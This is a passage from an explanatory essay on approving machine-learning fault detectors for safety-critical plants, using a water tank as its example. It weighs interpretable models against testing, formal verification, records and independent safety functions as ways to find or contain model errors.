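A plant can avoid the need for separate explanations by choosing a readable model, one whose rules or equations a person can follow. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation agreeing with a model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere, and its reader cannot tell where. She also finds that careful work often produces a readable model that predicts about as well as a complicated one when the inputs have a clear meaning, as sensor readings do. She reasons that if many different models fit the data equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

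The tank shows what a plant gains. Take the detector that checks only the level, predicts a change of 10q − 10 millimetres in ten seconds for an inflow of q litres a second, and raises an alarm above 14 points. If the level reading freezes, the observed change is zero, and the score is

S = ((10q − 10) / 2)² = 25 (q − 1)²

At the usual inflow of 2 litres a second, S is 25 and the alarm sounds. But S exceeds 14 only if q is above about 1.75 or below about 0.25. If low supply pressure reduces the inflow to 1.5 litres a second, S is 6.25 and the alarm does not sound, while the real level rises by half a millimetre a second. Water that starts at 600 millimetres reaches the rim in a little over 13 minutes. The model has learned the correct relation, and the detector would pass a test with frozen sensors at normal pressure. Anyone who can rearrange the equation finds the error and sees two possible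 repairs, a lower threshold or a comparison over a longer period.

Critics reply that many tasks have no readable solution of comparable quality. Gebhardt and colleagues describe a conflict between making a model explainable and preserving its performance. In the railway project, researchers at TU Chemnitz considered tree regularisation, which trains a neural network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. They found two publications reporting success with the method, which was used mainly in medicine, but dropped the idea because they assumed, without testing, that decision trees could not be complex enough for their examples. This assumption is plausible for camera images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself, but less so for a tank with three signals. In security research, the simple linear model that outperformed VulDeePecker supports Rudin's position.

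Being able to read a model also does not guarantee that a person will judge it well. In the experiment with apartment prices, people who saw a model's coefficients were worse at correcting its mistakes. And a linear model can be too large to check by eye. A linear detector with the 690 inputs of the SWaT detector in the ShaTS study would have 690 coefficients for each reading it predicts.

### Other ways to find or contain errors

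The alternatives to explanations differ in which errors they can deal with:

| Alternative | What it does about hidden errors | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Makes errors of architecture, configuration and training visible to a competent reader | Wrong rules that look sensible |
| Physical equations and fixed rules | Avoid errors of training | Missing effects and wrong constants |
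| Fault-injection tests | Find any error that acts in a tested condition | Conditions that nobody tested |
| Formal verification | Finds every violation of a stated property within stated limits | Properties that nobody stated |
| Data and configuration records | Reveal wrong units, gaps and unusual circumstances during recording | Errors that arise by chance in training |
| Independent safety function | Limits the harm without finding the error | Harm that it does not cover |

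A physical equation for the tank's level cannot learn a technician's cleaning routine from the records. It can still contain a wrong constant, such as an outdated figure for the tank's base, and a chemical process may involve effects that nobody can write down accurately. Even so, such a model is easier to approve. TU Chemnitz concludes that developers can treat non-learning AI much like ordinary software. Gebhardt and colleagues consider expert systems, which apply rules written by people, a better fit for nuclear requirements than neural networks.

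Fault-injection tests normally require testers to know the right answer for each fault. Gebhardt and colleagues suggest metamorphic tests for cases in which testers don't know it. Like some stress tests, these check only whether a change to the inputs has the expected effect. At the tank, an engineer could add 100 millimetres to every level reading in a window. Because the tank has straight walls, the predicted level should rise by exactly 100 millimetres and the alarm score should stay the same. If not, the model has learned something about the absolute level that has no basis in physics. The test works on any window from normal operation, but it cannot detect errors that affect the original and shifted windows equally.

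Formal verification covers every case within set limits instead of a sample. The frozen-sensor calculation is a small example because it holds for every possible inflow. For a neural network, software has to do the same with a vast number of interlocking calculations. Gebhardt and colleagues call this a challenge for deep networks and mention specialised methods that prove limited properties, such as bounds on the output. For the detector with the blind hour, a suitable property would be "a level that stays constant for a minute while the valve is open raises an alarm at any time of day". If the network were small enough, the software could return half past two in the morning as a counterexample. If an engineer left out "at any time of day" and fixed the clock at noon, the proof would be correct but wouldn't reveal the error.

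Records can reveal the same error without anyone examining the model's internals. The maintenance log would show that the level sensor was cleaned every night. TU Chemnitz found that developers can check the required properties of training data almost exclusively through audits, and only partly through tests. The project considered the greatest obstacle to be the lack of models that describe what the training data mean. A plant has an advantage here because its logs usually record what happened at the time, but someone has to compare them with the training data. Records are of little use against errors that depend on the random seed.

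The railway standards require that systematic errors lead to a safe reaction. TU Chemnitz proposes a separate monitoring device as an independent safety function to check whether the AI's results are plausible. According to the project, this will not be possible in every application, which limits the use of AI where safety requirements are high.

Its other proposal is to run two different models and compare their results. This depends on the models failing at different times. Suppose each of two detectors misses 5% of faults. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same fact only 0.25% of the time. But if both learned from the same weeks of records, they share the blind hour. Since 4.2% of random faults occur in that hour, the two together miss at least 4.2%. The project could not establish how a developer would prove that two models, their training and their data are sufficiently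 independent.

### Whether approval should depend on explanations

Some engineers would make an explanation a condition of approval. The railway project's reading of the standards suggests the same condition, and Gebhardt and colleagues write that AI systems in safety-critical areas must be explainable to people. They also cite a Fraunhofer IPA white paper that describes opaque models as a considerable obstacle to assessment and certification. But it is difficult to decide what would count as an explanation, and Gebhardt and colleagues themselves warn that explanations produced after the fact can mislead.

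If an assessor accepts any explanation, the vendor can win approval with a convincing display that makes the system no safer. Requiring an analysis of everything the model has learned would amount to a ban on large neural networks, because none can pass that test at present. A ban may be right for a function whose failure could kill people and that has no other safeguard, but it would be hard to justify for a model that suggests when to replace a valve.

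Some approaches treat an explanation as one item of evidence among several. The scheme that Gebhardt and colleagues developed for assessing qualification procedures covers three main factors, which are explainability and ease of use, technical safety and robustness, and mathematical foundations and data management. An assessor first checks whether a procedure addresses each factor at all, then examines its components, and finally the specific methods. One of the procedures they examined is AMLAS, a process from the University of York for building a safety case for machine learning. It covers scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment in turn, and sets goals for each phase without prescribing methods. Explanations could serve as evidence in several of these phases.

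This approach fits the mixed record of explanations better than a strict condition does, because when a heat map raises a doubt, a test can settle it. However, the scheme does not specify how much one factor may make up for another, so an assessor could let an impressive dashboard outweigh sparse testing. A plant can prevent this by setting a checkable minimum for each kind of evidence, so that a good explanation never excuses a failed fault-injection test.

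A third position is that explanations are unnecessary if a model is well tested and its possible effects are bounded. TU Chemnitz asked how far systems could be approved without explainability if society accepted some residual risk, but did not determine a limit. The project described a cautious way to gather evidence, in which the AI runs alongside the existing system without any responsibility for safety and engineers compare the two. Under this proposal, the formal tests must come first because a field trial cannot replace them. Aviation takes a related approach by starting with systems that only assist the pilot, such as one that recognises a runway in camera images.

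Testing and bounding protect differently against an attacker. A good test record shows that failures are rare under the tested conditions, but an intruder can look for conditions the tests left out. The float switch at 900 millimetres works at any hour and against any false reading, as long as the intruder cannot reach it. So the waterworks could reasonably do without an explanation of its detector when the aim is to prevent overflow.

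However, the switch cannot keep the tank from running dry. The waterworks still depends on the detector to catch that failure, so it has reason to inspect what the detector has learned. It could also fit a second switch that opens a bypass when the water falls below 300 millimetres, which would probably cost less than 28 test models and several teams of engineers.
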